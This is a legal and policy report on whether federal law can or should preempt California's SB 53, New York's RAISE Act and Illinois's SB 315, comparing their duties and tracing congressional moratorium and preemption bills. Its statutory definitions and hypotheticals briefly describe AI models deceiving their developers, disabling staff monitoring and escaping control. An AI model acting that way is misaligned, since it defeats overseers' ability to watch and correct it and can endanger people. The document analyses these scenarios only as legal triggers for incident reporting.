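# National-Security Arguments for Federal Preemption of State Frontier AI Laws

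## How federal law can override state AI laws

Federal preemption occurs when valid federal law displaces state law. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023) explains that preemptive federal statutes shape most major industries, including drugs, banking, air travel and car safety. Since 2025, the White House and parts of Congress have tried to preempt state AI laws, often arguing that a patchwork of state laws would hold American companies back in competition with China.

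California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, the state laws at the center of the dispute, all address catastrophic risk from frontier models. The laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model (one that can do many tasks, such as writing, coding and answering questions) trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

States began regulating AI before Congress did, for reasons that predate the technology. Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, point out that state legislators tend to act when they think a technology needs rules and gridlock makes a national law unlikely. Sometimes they hope to force Congress to act, or to have something to bargain with once it does. Car emissions followed this pattern. California set the country's first limits in the early 1960s because of smog over Los Angeles, and carmakers insisted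 that California was a special case. They began asking for a national standard only when New York, Pennsylvania and other states started considering their own rules. In 1967 Congress agreed to override state emissions rules but let only California apply for a waiver.

### The Supremacy Clause

Preemption rests on the Supremacy Clause in Article VI of the U.S. Constitution. The clause makes the Constitution, the federal laws Congress passes under it, and treaties "the supreme Law of the Land," and requires state judges to follow them even when state law conflicts.

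The Supremacy Clause determines which law prevails when federal and state law conflict, but it does not give Congress any power to legislate. The Supreme Court called it "a rule of decision" in *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2018). To override state law, Congress must therefore act under a power that the Constitution grants elsewhere, such as the power over interstate commerce. Its law must also regulate private people or companies, because Congress may not give orders to state legislatures.

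The provision at issue in *Murphy*, which forbade states to authorize sports betting, failed that last condition. It neither gave anyone a federal right to run a betting business nor prohibited anyone from running one, so the Court treated it as only a command to the states. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 is worded similarly, providing that no state shall enact or enforce laws on airline rates, routes or services. But the Court read that clause as giving airlines a right to set fares and routes subject only to federal constraints.

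The distinction matters for any bill that would simply stop states from regulating AI. Fu and Phillips-Robins read the case law as requiring such a bill to include a federal scheme that regulates the companies involved. The airline example suggests that it might be enough to give developers a federal right to build models free of state rules. That is an inference, though, and *Murphy* leaves open how much federal regulation must accompany such a right.

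### Express, field and conflict preemption

In express preemption, Congress states in a statute that federal law displaces state law, as it did for airline fares and routes. How much state law is displaced depends on the statute's wording. According to the Congressional Research Service, courts give a very broad reading to clauses that displace state laws "related to" a subject. A clause that displaces only state laws on subjects that federal rules are "covering" is narrower. In a railroad case under the narrower wording, federal speed limits preempted a state-law claim that a train had gone too fast, but a claim about poor warning devices at the crossing was allowed to proceed.

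Field preemption needs no such clause. Courts infer it when federal regulation of a subject is so thorough that it leaves no room for state law, or when the federal interest is dominant. In *Arizona v. United States* (2012), for example, the Supreme Court struck down a state penalty for immigrants who failed to carry their federal registration papers, even though federal law punished the same conduct. Judges are wary of inferring field preemption because it displaces even state laws that agree with federal ones, and the Court has held that a detailed federal scheme alone does not show that Congress meant to exclude the states.

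Federal law overrides state law through conflict preemption in two situations. Impossibility preemption applies when no one could obey both laws, as would happen if federal law banned avocados with more than 7% oil and a state banned those with less than 8%. Obstacle preemption applies when a company could obey both laws but the state law would defeat Congress's purpose. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court rejected state claims that a car should have had a driver's airbag, because federal regulators had deliberately left carmakers a choice among several safety devices.

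### The presumption in favor of state safety law

In some preemption cases, judges are supposed to start with a presumption in favor of state law. The leading modern statement of this presumption is the Supreme Court's *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009). A physician assistant at a Vermont clinic injected Diana Levine with an antinausea drug, which entered an artery and caused gangrene, and doctors amputated her forearm. She sued the manufacturer under state law for an inadequate warning label, and the manufacturer replied that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the label.

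Levine won. The Court presumed that federal law does not displace the states' "historic police powers," their general authority to protect health, safety and welfare, unless that was "the clear and manifest purpose of Congress." The manufacturer could have strengthened its warning without asking the FDA first, and the Court saw no sign that Congress wanted to bar suits like Levine's.

Courts do not apply the presumption against preemption consistently. The Congressional Research Service lists several cases in which the Supreme Court ruled for preemption without mentioning the presumption. A 2016 decision suggested that it does not apply where Congress has written an express preemption clause. Several federal appeals courts have since followed that suggestion, including the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, but the Third Circuit still applies the presumption in areas that states have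 historically regulated. In an older case on oil tankers, the Court did not apply the presumption because the federal government had long been active in the area. *Wyeth* seemed to retreat from that reasoning, and it remains unclear whether a history of federal involvement removes the presumption.

For frontier models, the presumption would probably matter most if Congress passed an AI statute that left its effect on state law vague, and it might not matter at all if the statute had a plainly worded preemption clause. A federal lawyer who could present AI as a matter of national security, long a federal concern, could also cite the tanker case.

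### One reporting rule under a floor, a ceiling and a moratorium

Suppose a state requires AI developers to report any serious incident to a state office within 72 hours of discovering it, and Congress then passes a statute requiring a report to a federal agency within ten days.

If the federal deadline is a floor, meaning a minimum that leaves stricter state laws in force, the state's 72-hour rule still applies. The developer must report to the state by day three and to the federal agency by day ten, and in practice it might send both reports at once. Congress usually creates a floor through a savings clause, a provision that protects certain state laws from preemption. The savings clause in federal water-pollution law preserves the states' right to set their own limits on discharges.

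A ceiling is a federal standard that states may not exceed. It would override the state's 72-hour rule and give the developer the full ten days. Congress can create a ceiling by displacing state requirements that are "in addition to, or different than" the federal ones. That wording would displace the 72-hour rule even if a developer could easily meet both deadlines. States may still have a role. When Congress set national rules for nutrition labels, it let states enforce those rules but not change them.

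A moratorium bans making or enforcing state laws for a set time, with or without a federal rule in their place. If Congress imposed a three-year moratorium without the ten-day statute, the developer would not have to report to anyone. The state's 72-hour rule would remain law but be unenforceable until year four, when it would apply again unless Congress had extended the ban or the state had repealed the rule. The moratorium that the Senate rejected in July 2025 at first had no federal replacement. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a bipartisan draft of June 2026 that would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks while barring state laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. Under a law like that, the developer would have to file the federal report but would owe the state nothing until the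 ban expired.

If Congress passed the ten-day rule without mentioning state law, the outcome would depend on conflict preemption. A developer could meet both deadlines by reporting on day three, unless the federal statute forbade disclosure before day ten. The developer's stronger argument would be that Congress chose ten days to let companies investigate before reporting, and that a 72-hour deadline defeats that purpose. This is the *Geier* argument, and it is about as likely to fail as to succeed. In a later case about rear seatbelts, federal rules had again given carmakers a choice, but the Court found that the choice was not a significant federal objective and let the state claim proceed.

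### Orders, lawsuits and grant conditions

A president cannot achieve any of these results by executive order alone. An order has legal effect only if it draws on the president's own constitutional powers or on power that Congress has delegated, and a later president can generally revoke it (Richards 2021, *Executive Orders*). In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court struck down an order to take over steel mills because neither the Constitution nor any statute authorized it.

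Most executive orders are instructions to federal officials. Bullock (2025) notes in *Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption* that presidents generally cannot preempt state laws "by presidential fiat," and that the draft order then circulating did not claim to. Congress had twice declined to preempt state AI laws, The Spokesman-Review reported, before President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 in December 2025. Signing the order therefore did not invalidate any of those laws.

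Unlike the president, a federal agency can sometimes preempt state law. A regulation with the force of law overrides conflicting state rules if Congress gave the agency authority to issue it. An agency's opinion does not preempt state law. In *Wyeth*, the FDA had declared in the preamble to a regulation that suits like Levine's interfered with its work, but the Court did not defer to that declaration.

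The executive branch can also sue to block a state law or support someone else's suit. Judges decide these cases under existing law, usually one state statute at a time. An executive order gives the government no new legal grounds; according to IA Magazine's *Trump Takes Aim at State Regulation of AI*, the December order left state requirements no more open to challenge than before. Lawsuits can also fail for reasons that have little to do with AI. In July 2026 the AI company xAI challenged a Minnesota ban on software that makes fake nude images of people. It relied on the First Amendment rather than preemption, and the Justice Department filed in its support, according to Constantin's *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (2026). The judge refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge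 Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI has appealed.

Under a funding condition, the federal government offers a state a grant on terms such as not enforcing a certain AI law. The state can refuse the money and keep the law, but some states need the money more than others. Bullock quotes two commentators who expected small rural states to need the federal broadband money at stake, while California and New York could do without it. Courts can also reject the terms. In November 2025 a federal court in Rhode Island struck down immigration-enforcement conditions on transportation grants, holding among other things that the Department of Transportation had gone beyond what Congress authorized. A year later a federal judge in the same state permanently barred similar conditions on public safety grants, according to Law360's *DOJ Can't Tie State Grants To Immigration Enforcement*.

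Only a statute changes the law for every state at once, and it lasts until Congress repeals it or a court strikes it down.

### The case from national security

Bullock has no doubt that Congress could preempt at least some state AI laws by statute, though whether it should is much less clear. Fu and Phillips-Robins find that Congress has overridden state technology laws for three main reasons: to stop conflicting rules from splitting a national industry, to rein in a single outlier state, and to draw on federal expertise, especially in national security. They think the third reason applies fairly well to advanced AI models. Federal agencies already know a good deal about chemical and biological weapons, for instance, and can hire technical staff more easily than a state can.

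The history of federal preemption gives its supporters some reasons for caution. Congress has rarely overridden state law without putting a federal rule in its place, and it has rarely taken over an entire subject. Even nuclear power, a highly sensitive technology, never came under exclusive federal control. The federal government regulates nuclear safety, but the Supreme Court let California restrict new plants on economic grounds and let an injured worker collect damages under state law. A single federal rule can also be strict. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would override state AI laws but also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block the release of unsafe models.

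Does national security justify a single federal rule for frontier models, and if so, should that rule be a floor or a ceiling? Would a war over Taiwan strengthen the case? Such a war here means any armed conflict or blockade between China and Taiwan, with or without American forces in combat. No such war is under way. If one began, it might give the president and Congress legal powers over AI developers that they lack in peacetime, or it might only make the existing arguments feel more urgent, leaving state laws unchanged.

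## What the California, New York and Illinois laws require

New York and Illinois took most of the wording of their frontier AI laws from California's SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. In 2024 he had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, and asked a group of experts for another plan, and SB 53 follows that group's report. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described SB 53 as much narrower than SB 1047 and "very light-touch."

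According to GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), California trusts AI companies to design their own ways of managing risk and to disclose the evidence, and public bodies then check the companies' claims. SB 53 is weaker on checking, since it gives no state official a right to inspect a model or audit a developer.

### California's SB 53

Developers' duties depend on computing power and revenue. GovBuddy's *SB 53* reproduces the enacted text, which defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties fall on large developers.

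The law addresses "catastrophic risk," which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

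California requires a large developer to publish a safety framework, or "frontier AI framework," that addresses ten topics. These include how the developer decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, how it uses outside evaluators, how it protects the weights (the numerical values that make up a trained model) of unreleased models, and how it handles risks from models that only its own staff use. The law sets no maximum level of risk, but the developer must comply with its own framework and must publish and justify any material change within 30 days.

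Frontier developers must also publish a transparency report for each new frontier model no later than its release. The report must list basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. The "system cards" that AI companies already publish with their models satisfy this duty if they contain the required information. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of risks from internal use, normally every three months.

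A frontier developer has 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident to the same office. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law recognizes four kinds of incident:

- theft of model weights, or unauthorized access or changes to them, that results in death or bodily injury
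- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception, outside a test designed to elicit it, to get around its developer's controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The first item applies only if someone is hurt, so SB 53 would not require a report if a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model's weights without hurting anyone. New York and Illinois use the same definition, so none of the three laws would require developers to report the theft that national-security officials probably worry about most.

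SB 53 also protects whistleblowers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not prevent these employees from telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law, and may not punish them for doing so. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel. If an employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure. An employee who wins can recover attorney's fees.

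Only the attorney general can seek the law's civil penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation depending on severity. The penalty clause applies only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that fails to report an incident breaks the law but faces no civil penalty under that clause.

### New York's RAISE Act before and after its amendment

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California enacted SB 53. The June text applied to any developer that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million on computing to train such models, according to National Law Review's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). *Guide to the RAISE Act* adds that developers had 72 hours to disclose an incident and faced penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30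 million for later ones.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. In her signing memorandum, she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity," as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), she had opened negotiations with a near copy of SB 53, and legislators negotiated a handful of stronger provisions back in. Hochul signed the resulting amendment on March 27, 2026, and the act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

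The amendment, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaces the June text with a new article. It swaps the spending test for developers for California's $500 million revenue test. It also drops the separate requirement that a model cost more than $100 million to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). These changes affect which companies carry the heavier duties. A startup that spends $300 million on training but earns little would have been a large developer under the June text but is not one now. A rich company that trains a frontier model for $60 million was outside the June text but is now covered.

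The revised law keeps the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. It cuts the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. It also covers fewer types of incidents. According to National Law Review, the earlier version included theft or escape of model weights even if no one was injured.

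New York's stronger provisions mostly concern a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's financial regulator. The office receives incident reports and can write rules, including ones that add reporting or publication requirements. SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services no such general power. A large developer must file a disclosure statement with the New York office, renew it at least every two years and pay a share of the office's costs. A privately held developer's statement must name everyone who owns 5% or more of the company.

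New York bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current statement on file. The act sets no safety test that a developer must pass before filing, though the requirement resembles a license. The penalty for not having a statement is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid share of costs. The amended act has no whistleblower section.

### Illinois's SB 315

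Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, passed both chambers almost unanimously in May 2026, according to CBS News' *Pritzker signs new Illinois law creating accountability for artificial intelligence developers*. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6. Most of it takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the duties to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor begin a year later.

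The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance with its framework and transparency duties. This requirement is the first of its kind in a state AI law (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, assesses the developer's internal controls and describes any material departures from the requirements. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

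Such an audit could reveal that a company skipped tests for bioweapons risk that it had promised to run. It would not show the public whether a company's tests were good enough, because the auditor checks compliance with a standard that the developer mostly writes.

The Illinois law otherwise combines features of the two older laws. Like New York's, it has a 72-hour deadline, a disclosure statement, shared costs and penalties of $1 million and $3 million. Its whistleblower rules closely follow California's but omit the provisions on attorney's fees and the burden of proof. Incident reports go to both the attorney general and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security.

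### How much of a patchwork the laws form

The table compares the laws as they will stand once every provision is in force.

| Duty or rule | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, amended) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
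| Large developer | More than $500 million in annual revenue | Same | Same |
| Safety framework | Ten topics, yearly review | Same topics, described "in detail" | Same topics, yearly review |
| Transparency report | At or before release | Same | Same, with machine-readable summaries from large developers |
| Summary of risks from internal use | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | Same, but the state must agree to a different schedule | Same as New York |
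| Incident report | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Disclosure statement and fees | None | Renewal every two years | Yearly renewal |
| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the act | Yes |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
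| Equivalent federal rule | Can replace the incident-reporting duties | Can replace incident reports, with copies to the state | Can replace the whole act, if the federal rule requires audits |
| Exception for federal contracts | Yes | None | None |

Levi and colleagues call the laws part of an "emerging patchwork," while the laws' sponsors see them as the start of a common standard. Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Capitol News Illinois described Pritzker's signing of the Illinois law as part of a push for a state-led national framework in place of federal rules.

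On the text alone, the sponsors have the stronger argument. The central definitions are almost identical, and no state forbids what another requires. Suppose that in 2027 a large developer finds that a frontier model has deceived its staff and disabled their monitoring, and that this clearly counts as a critical safety incident. The developer would have 72 hours to notify the New York office and the two Illinois recipients, and 15 days to notify California. One short statement sent to all four recipients within 72 hours would probably satisfy every state. If the developer told nobody, the penalties for a first violation in each state would total at most $3 million, or 0.6% of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as large.

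The three laws differ mostly in filing dates, recipients and fees. Only Illinois requires an audit, but commissioning one does not break the law in New York or California. A company can comply with all three laws by following the strictest rule on each point.

The three laws could still diverge. New York's office can add reporting requirements by rule, and in November 2026 California announced next steps toward mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). "Patchwork" describes state AI law as a whole better than it describes these three statutes. A count of all state AI laws is weak evidence for overriding SB 53 because it includes laws unrelated to catastrophic risk, such as Minnesota's ban on software that makes fake nude images.

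California and Illinois preempt local rules on frontier AI, much as federal proposals would preempt state laws. SB 53 overrides local rules on frontier developers' catastrophic risks adopted since the start of 2025, and Illinois reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state.

### Clauses that make room for federal interests

All three laws let a developer redact the documents it publishes when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or "the national security of the United States," or to comply with another law. The last ground would cover classified information, whose disclosure federal law restricts. The developer decides what to redact without a federal official's approval. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as the reason for the redaction allows, and keep the full version for five years.

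The power to redact published documents largely addresses the worry that Chinese engineers could learn secrets from an American company's website. It does less for reports that go to state officials. The laws protect incident reports and internal-risk summaries by exempting them from public-records requests, and they limit which officials may see the summaries. Before sharing an incident report, officials in California and Illinois must "strongly consider" risks to national security, while New York's office "may consider" them.

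Spies could target a state office that holds sensitive reports. The risk depends on what the reports contain, and the laws require only the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, and "a short and plain statement" describing it. Illinois's auditors will see far more, so the developer may require them to work on its premises and forbid them to copy documents or take notes.

#### Equivalent federal rules

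Each state also has a way to accept a federal rule in place of its own. In California, the Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's. A developer can then declare that it intends to follow the federal standard. Meeting that standard satisfies California's reporting section, and failing to meet it violates California law. Because a guidance document can qualify, a voluntary federal standard could become binding under California law on any developer that chose this route.

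New York offers a similar choice for incident reports, but the developer must send the state a copy whenever it reports to federal authorities. Illinois goes furthest, since its agency "shall" designate qualifying federal rules and a developer that follows one satisfies the entire act. To qualify, a federal rule must require independent audits at least substantially equivalent to Illinois's own, however strict it is in other ways.

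If a federal rule required incident reports within ten days, California could accept it, since its own limit is 15 days, provided the rule also matched the state's 24-hour duty for imminent danger. New York and Illinois could hardly accept it as equivalent to their 72-hour limit. These clauses spare developers duplicate work when federal requirements are at least about as strict as the state's, and each state decides whether they are. They would not satisfy anyone who wants federal law to cap how strict state rules can be.

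#### Federal contracts and federal activity

Only California has an exception for federal contracts. SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract" between a frontier developer and a federal entity. The act does not define "strictly conflicts," but the natural reading is that the developer must be unable to comply with both the contract and the act, much as in impossibility preemption. On that reading, a Defense Department contract that barred the developer from telling anyone outside the federal government about incidents on a classified system would conflict with the duty to report them to California. A tight delivery date would not create a strict conflict just because the transparency report made it harder to meet.

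As written, California's exception also covers every federal entity, including those with no role in defense, and the conflicting contract term need not serve national security. An agency and a developer could therefore free the developer from a California duty by agreeing to a term that contradicts it, although a court might refuse to apply the exception to a term with no other purpose. In New York and Illinois, a developer with the same contract would need a defense based on federal law itself.

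All three laws define catastrophic risk to exclude risks from "lawful activity of the federal government." If the military lawfully used a frontier model for cyberattacks, the developer's framework would not have to address the resulting danger. But the exclusion does not cover every critical safety incident. Loss of control that kills or injures someone counts as an incident whether or not it involves a catastrophic risk, so the text appears to require the developer to report it even if the military was using the model at the time.

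SB 53 also provides that it does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it. The Supremacy Clause would have the same effect without this provision.

### Models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations

According to Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). These models include some that advanced the state of the art. If the state laws use 10^26 operations as the threshold for a frontier model, they may not cover some leading models.

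The state laws count the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, clarified that Kaplan's figure includes these later stages as well as pretraining, the first and usually largest stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. backslashN (2026) reported the clarification in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. Most of the year's Claude releases therefore appear to fall outside the legal definition of a frontier model.

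Kaplan's statement does not exempt Anthropic from the laws. A company becomes a frontier developer by training one frontier model, or by starting to train a model that it intends to take past the threshold. Kaplan wrote only of most models, and Vladimir Nesov observed that Anthropic's larger Mythos and Fable models could still have used more than 10^26 operations. Kaplan's statement also concerns released models, while the state laws apply to unreleased ones too. Because Anthropic's revenue is far above $500 million, one model over the threshold would make it a large frontier developer.

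A large frontier developer's safety framework has to cover only its frontier models, not every model it makes. Its transparency reports are due when it releases a frontier model, and its incident reports also concern frontier models. If a Claude model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations, too few to make it a frontier model, escaped its developer's control and someone died, the developer would have no duty under these provisions to report it. California and Illinois encourage reports about smaller models but don't require them.

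California's whistleblower chapter is an exception because it defines catastrophic risk in terms of any "foundation model," meaning a general-purpose model of any size. An employee of a frontier developer is therefore also protected when reporting a catastrophic risk from a smaller model. Illinois limits its whistleblower protection for catastrophic dangers to frontier models.

The counting rule can also treat models of similar ability differently. In a hypothetical case, a company uses 7 × 10^25 operations to train a base model and 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. The total is 9 × 10^25, so the model is not a frontier model. The company later trains the same model with another 2 × 10^25 operations. The total reaches 1.1 × 10^26, so the new version needs a transparency report. If the company had instead trained a separate model from scratch with 9 × 10^25 operations and better methods,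 the count would have started from zero and no report would be due, even if that model were more capable.

In distillation, a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. The laws do not address whether the larger model's computing counts toward the smaller one's total. If it does not, a company could put much of a frontier model's ability into a product below the threshold.

Outsiders have little chance of checking any of this, because transparency reports do not have to state how much computing was used. The public learned how much computing Claude models need because Anthropic chose to disclose it in an article about whether laboratories should use a measure of pretraining performance to pace AI development.

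The gap weakens both sides' arguments about preemption. If SB 53 does not apply to most of a leading American developer's new models, it is harder to argue that the law slows that developer or that it protects the public from those models. Kaplan's figures on training computation cover only Anthropic, so it is unknown how far the same is true of other companies.

California's legislature expected its definitions to become outdated, so SB 53 directs the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions of frontier model and frontier developer by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. The department must consider how easily outsiders can verify whether a model is covered, and whether a developer can tell before training begins. Both considerations weigh against a threshold based on capability, which would track danger better, because nobody can measure a model's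 capability until the model exists.

California's department can only recommend changes, which the legislature would have to enact. Its recommendations must also align with any definition in federal law, as far as SB 53's purposes allow. If Congress enacted the FRONTIER Act or another bill with its own thresholds, those thresholds could therefore lead California to change its law even without preempting it. New York's office will propose updates in annual reports beginning in 2028, and Illinois's agency will do the same beginning by January 2029.

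## Bills in Congress: moratorium, ceiling and floor

House Republicans made the first serious attempt to override state AI laws in May 2025, before any state had enacted a frontier law. They proposed a moratorium on state laws without any federal rules for developers. After it failed, members of both parties began drafting a ceiling, meaning federal standards that states could not exceed. In November 2026, one of the ceiling's sponsors instead proposed a floor, meaning minimum federal standards that states could exceed.

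### The ten-year moratorium

Section 43201 of the House's 2025 budget bill gave the Commerce Department $500 million to modernize federal computer systems with AI. Subsection (c) would have stopped states and local governments, for ten years, from enforcing laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. It exempted laws that ease the use of AI, laws that treat AI like other technology, and criminal laws. The House passed the bill 215 to 214 on May 22, 2025.

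The ban covered only enforcement, so states could still have enacted new laws. California could have passed SB 53 that September, but its attorney general could not have sought a penalty under it until 2035.

Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, had to redesign the ban to fit the Senate's rules. Republicans were using budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority but excludes provisions with no real effect on the budget. Cruz therefore made the ban a condition of receiving money from BEAD, the federal program that pays for broadband in poorly served areas. In the later version, a state that wanted part of a new $500 million had to pause its AI laws for ten years. Opponents feared that the wording also endangered states' shares of the program's existing $42 billion.

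Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, objected because her state protects musicians against AI imitations of their voices. In late June she and Cruz agreed on a five-year pause with exceptions for laws on child safety and on people's names, voices and likenesses. But even exempted laws could not place an undue or disproportionate burden on AI, so companies could have challenged many of them. Blackburn abandoned the deal a day later. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

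Fewer senators opposed preemption than the vote suggests. Once the compromise had collapsed, the moratorium had no chance, and Cruz himself voted to remove it.

Cruz had argued that a patchwork of state rules would help China win the AI race, and when the deal failed he listed China among those who hated the moratorium. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposed it in the *New York Times* that June, writing that he sympathized with the worry about China but thought a ten-year ban was far too blunt for such a fast-moving technology. He wanted a federal transparency standard instead, which could then replace state laws.

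### The attempt to use the defense bill

In the autumn, supporters looked for another bill to carry the measure. *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025) dates the new push to November 17, when news broke that House Republican leaders were considering adding it to the National Defense Authorization Act. Congress passes that defense policy bill every year, so members often try to attach measures that could not pass alone.

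President Trump endorsed the idea the next day, writing that the United States "MUST have one Federal Standard" (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026) and warning that China would otherwise easily catch up. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* quotes him as saying that if Congress put the standard in the defense bill or passed it separately, "nobody will ever be able to compete with America."

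Opponents answered mainly by defending the states' authority. In a November 26 letter to the leaders of both parties, Rep. Matsui and other members of Congress opposed any attempt to revive a "sweeping moratorium" through the defense bill (Office of Rep. Matsui, 2025). Republicans dropped the measure in early December. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation credited a coalition of state lawmakers, parents, faith leaders, unions and whistleblowers. Republicans in Congress had persuaded Trump to hold back a draft executive order while they looked for a bill, and he signed an order after they failed to find one.

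Putting the moratorium in the defense bill would have made it easier to pass without making it a defense measure. The 2025 ban applied equally to state rules on hiring software and on bioweapons risk, and competition with China gives much less reason to override the hiring rules.

### Would a bare moratorium survive in court?

Section 43201(c) addressed only states, so it would have invited a challenge under *Murphy*, the sports-betting case.

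The Court has accepted similar wording in the Airline Deregulation Act, so the wording alone would not have settled the matter. Supporters could also cite the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which barred states from imposing new taxes on internet access, initially for three years, without creating a federal tax in their place.

Supporters of a moratorium on state AI rules could also argue that it looks much more like a federal right than the provision in *Murphy* did, because it would leave developers freer than before, while that provision gave casinos nothing.

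The airline comparison is imperfect, however, because the federal government had regulated airlines for forty years when Congress deregulated fares in 1978, and it kept its powers over safety and deceptive practices. Developers in 2025 faced general federal laws, such as the ban on deceptive business practices, but no federal scheme for frontier models. The core of the moratorium was probably constitutional if general laws are enough to satisfy *Murphy*, but unconstitutional if *Murphy* requires rules written for the industry.

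The ban appears to have covered state laws that limit how a state's own agencies use automated systems, for example to decide who gets benefits. That part would have been harder to defend, because stopping a state from governing its own offices gives no private company a right and so looks like a plain command to the state.

Cruz's broadband version largely avoided *Murphy* because a state could refuse the money. Courts would instead have asked whether the condition was clear, whether it was related to the grant's purpose, and whether it was coercive. The threat to the existing $42 billion would have mattered most to the last question.

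### The Great American AI Act

Blackburn, who had helped to defeat the moratorium, released her own draft of nearly 300 pages, the Trump America AI Act, in March 2026. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*, it was presented as a single federal rulebook, but its savings clause might have left many state laws on consumer protection, transparency and biased algorithms in force. It would also have repealed Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from many lawsuits over what users post. Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape* considered the draft unlikely to advance as written but said that parts of it might reappear in narrower bills.

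Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a more influential draft, the Great American AI Act, for comment on June 4, 2026. For three years, Section 121 would have barred state and local laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. States could still have regulated how people and businesses use AI.

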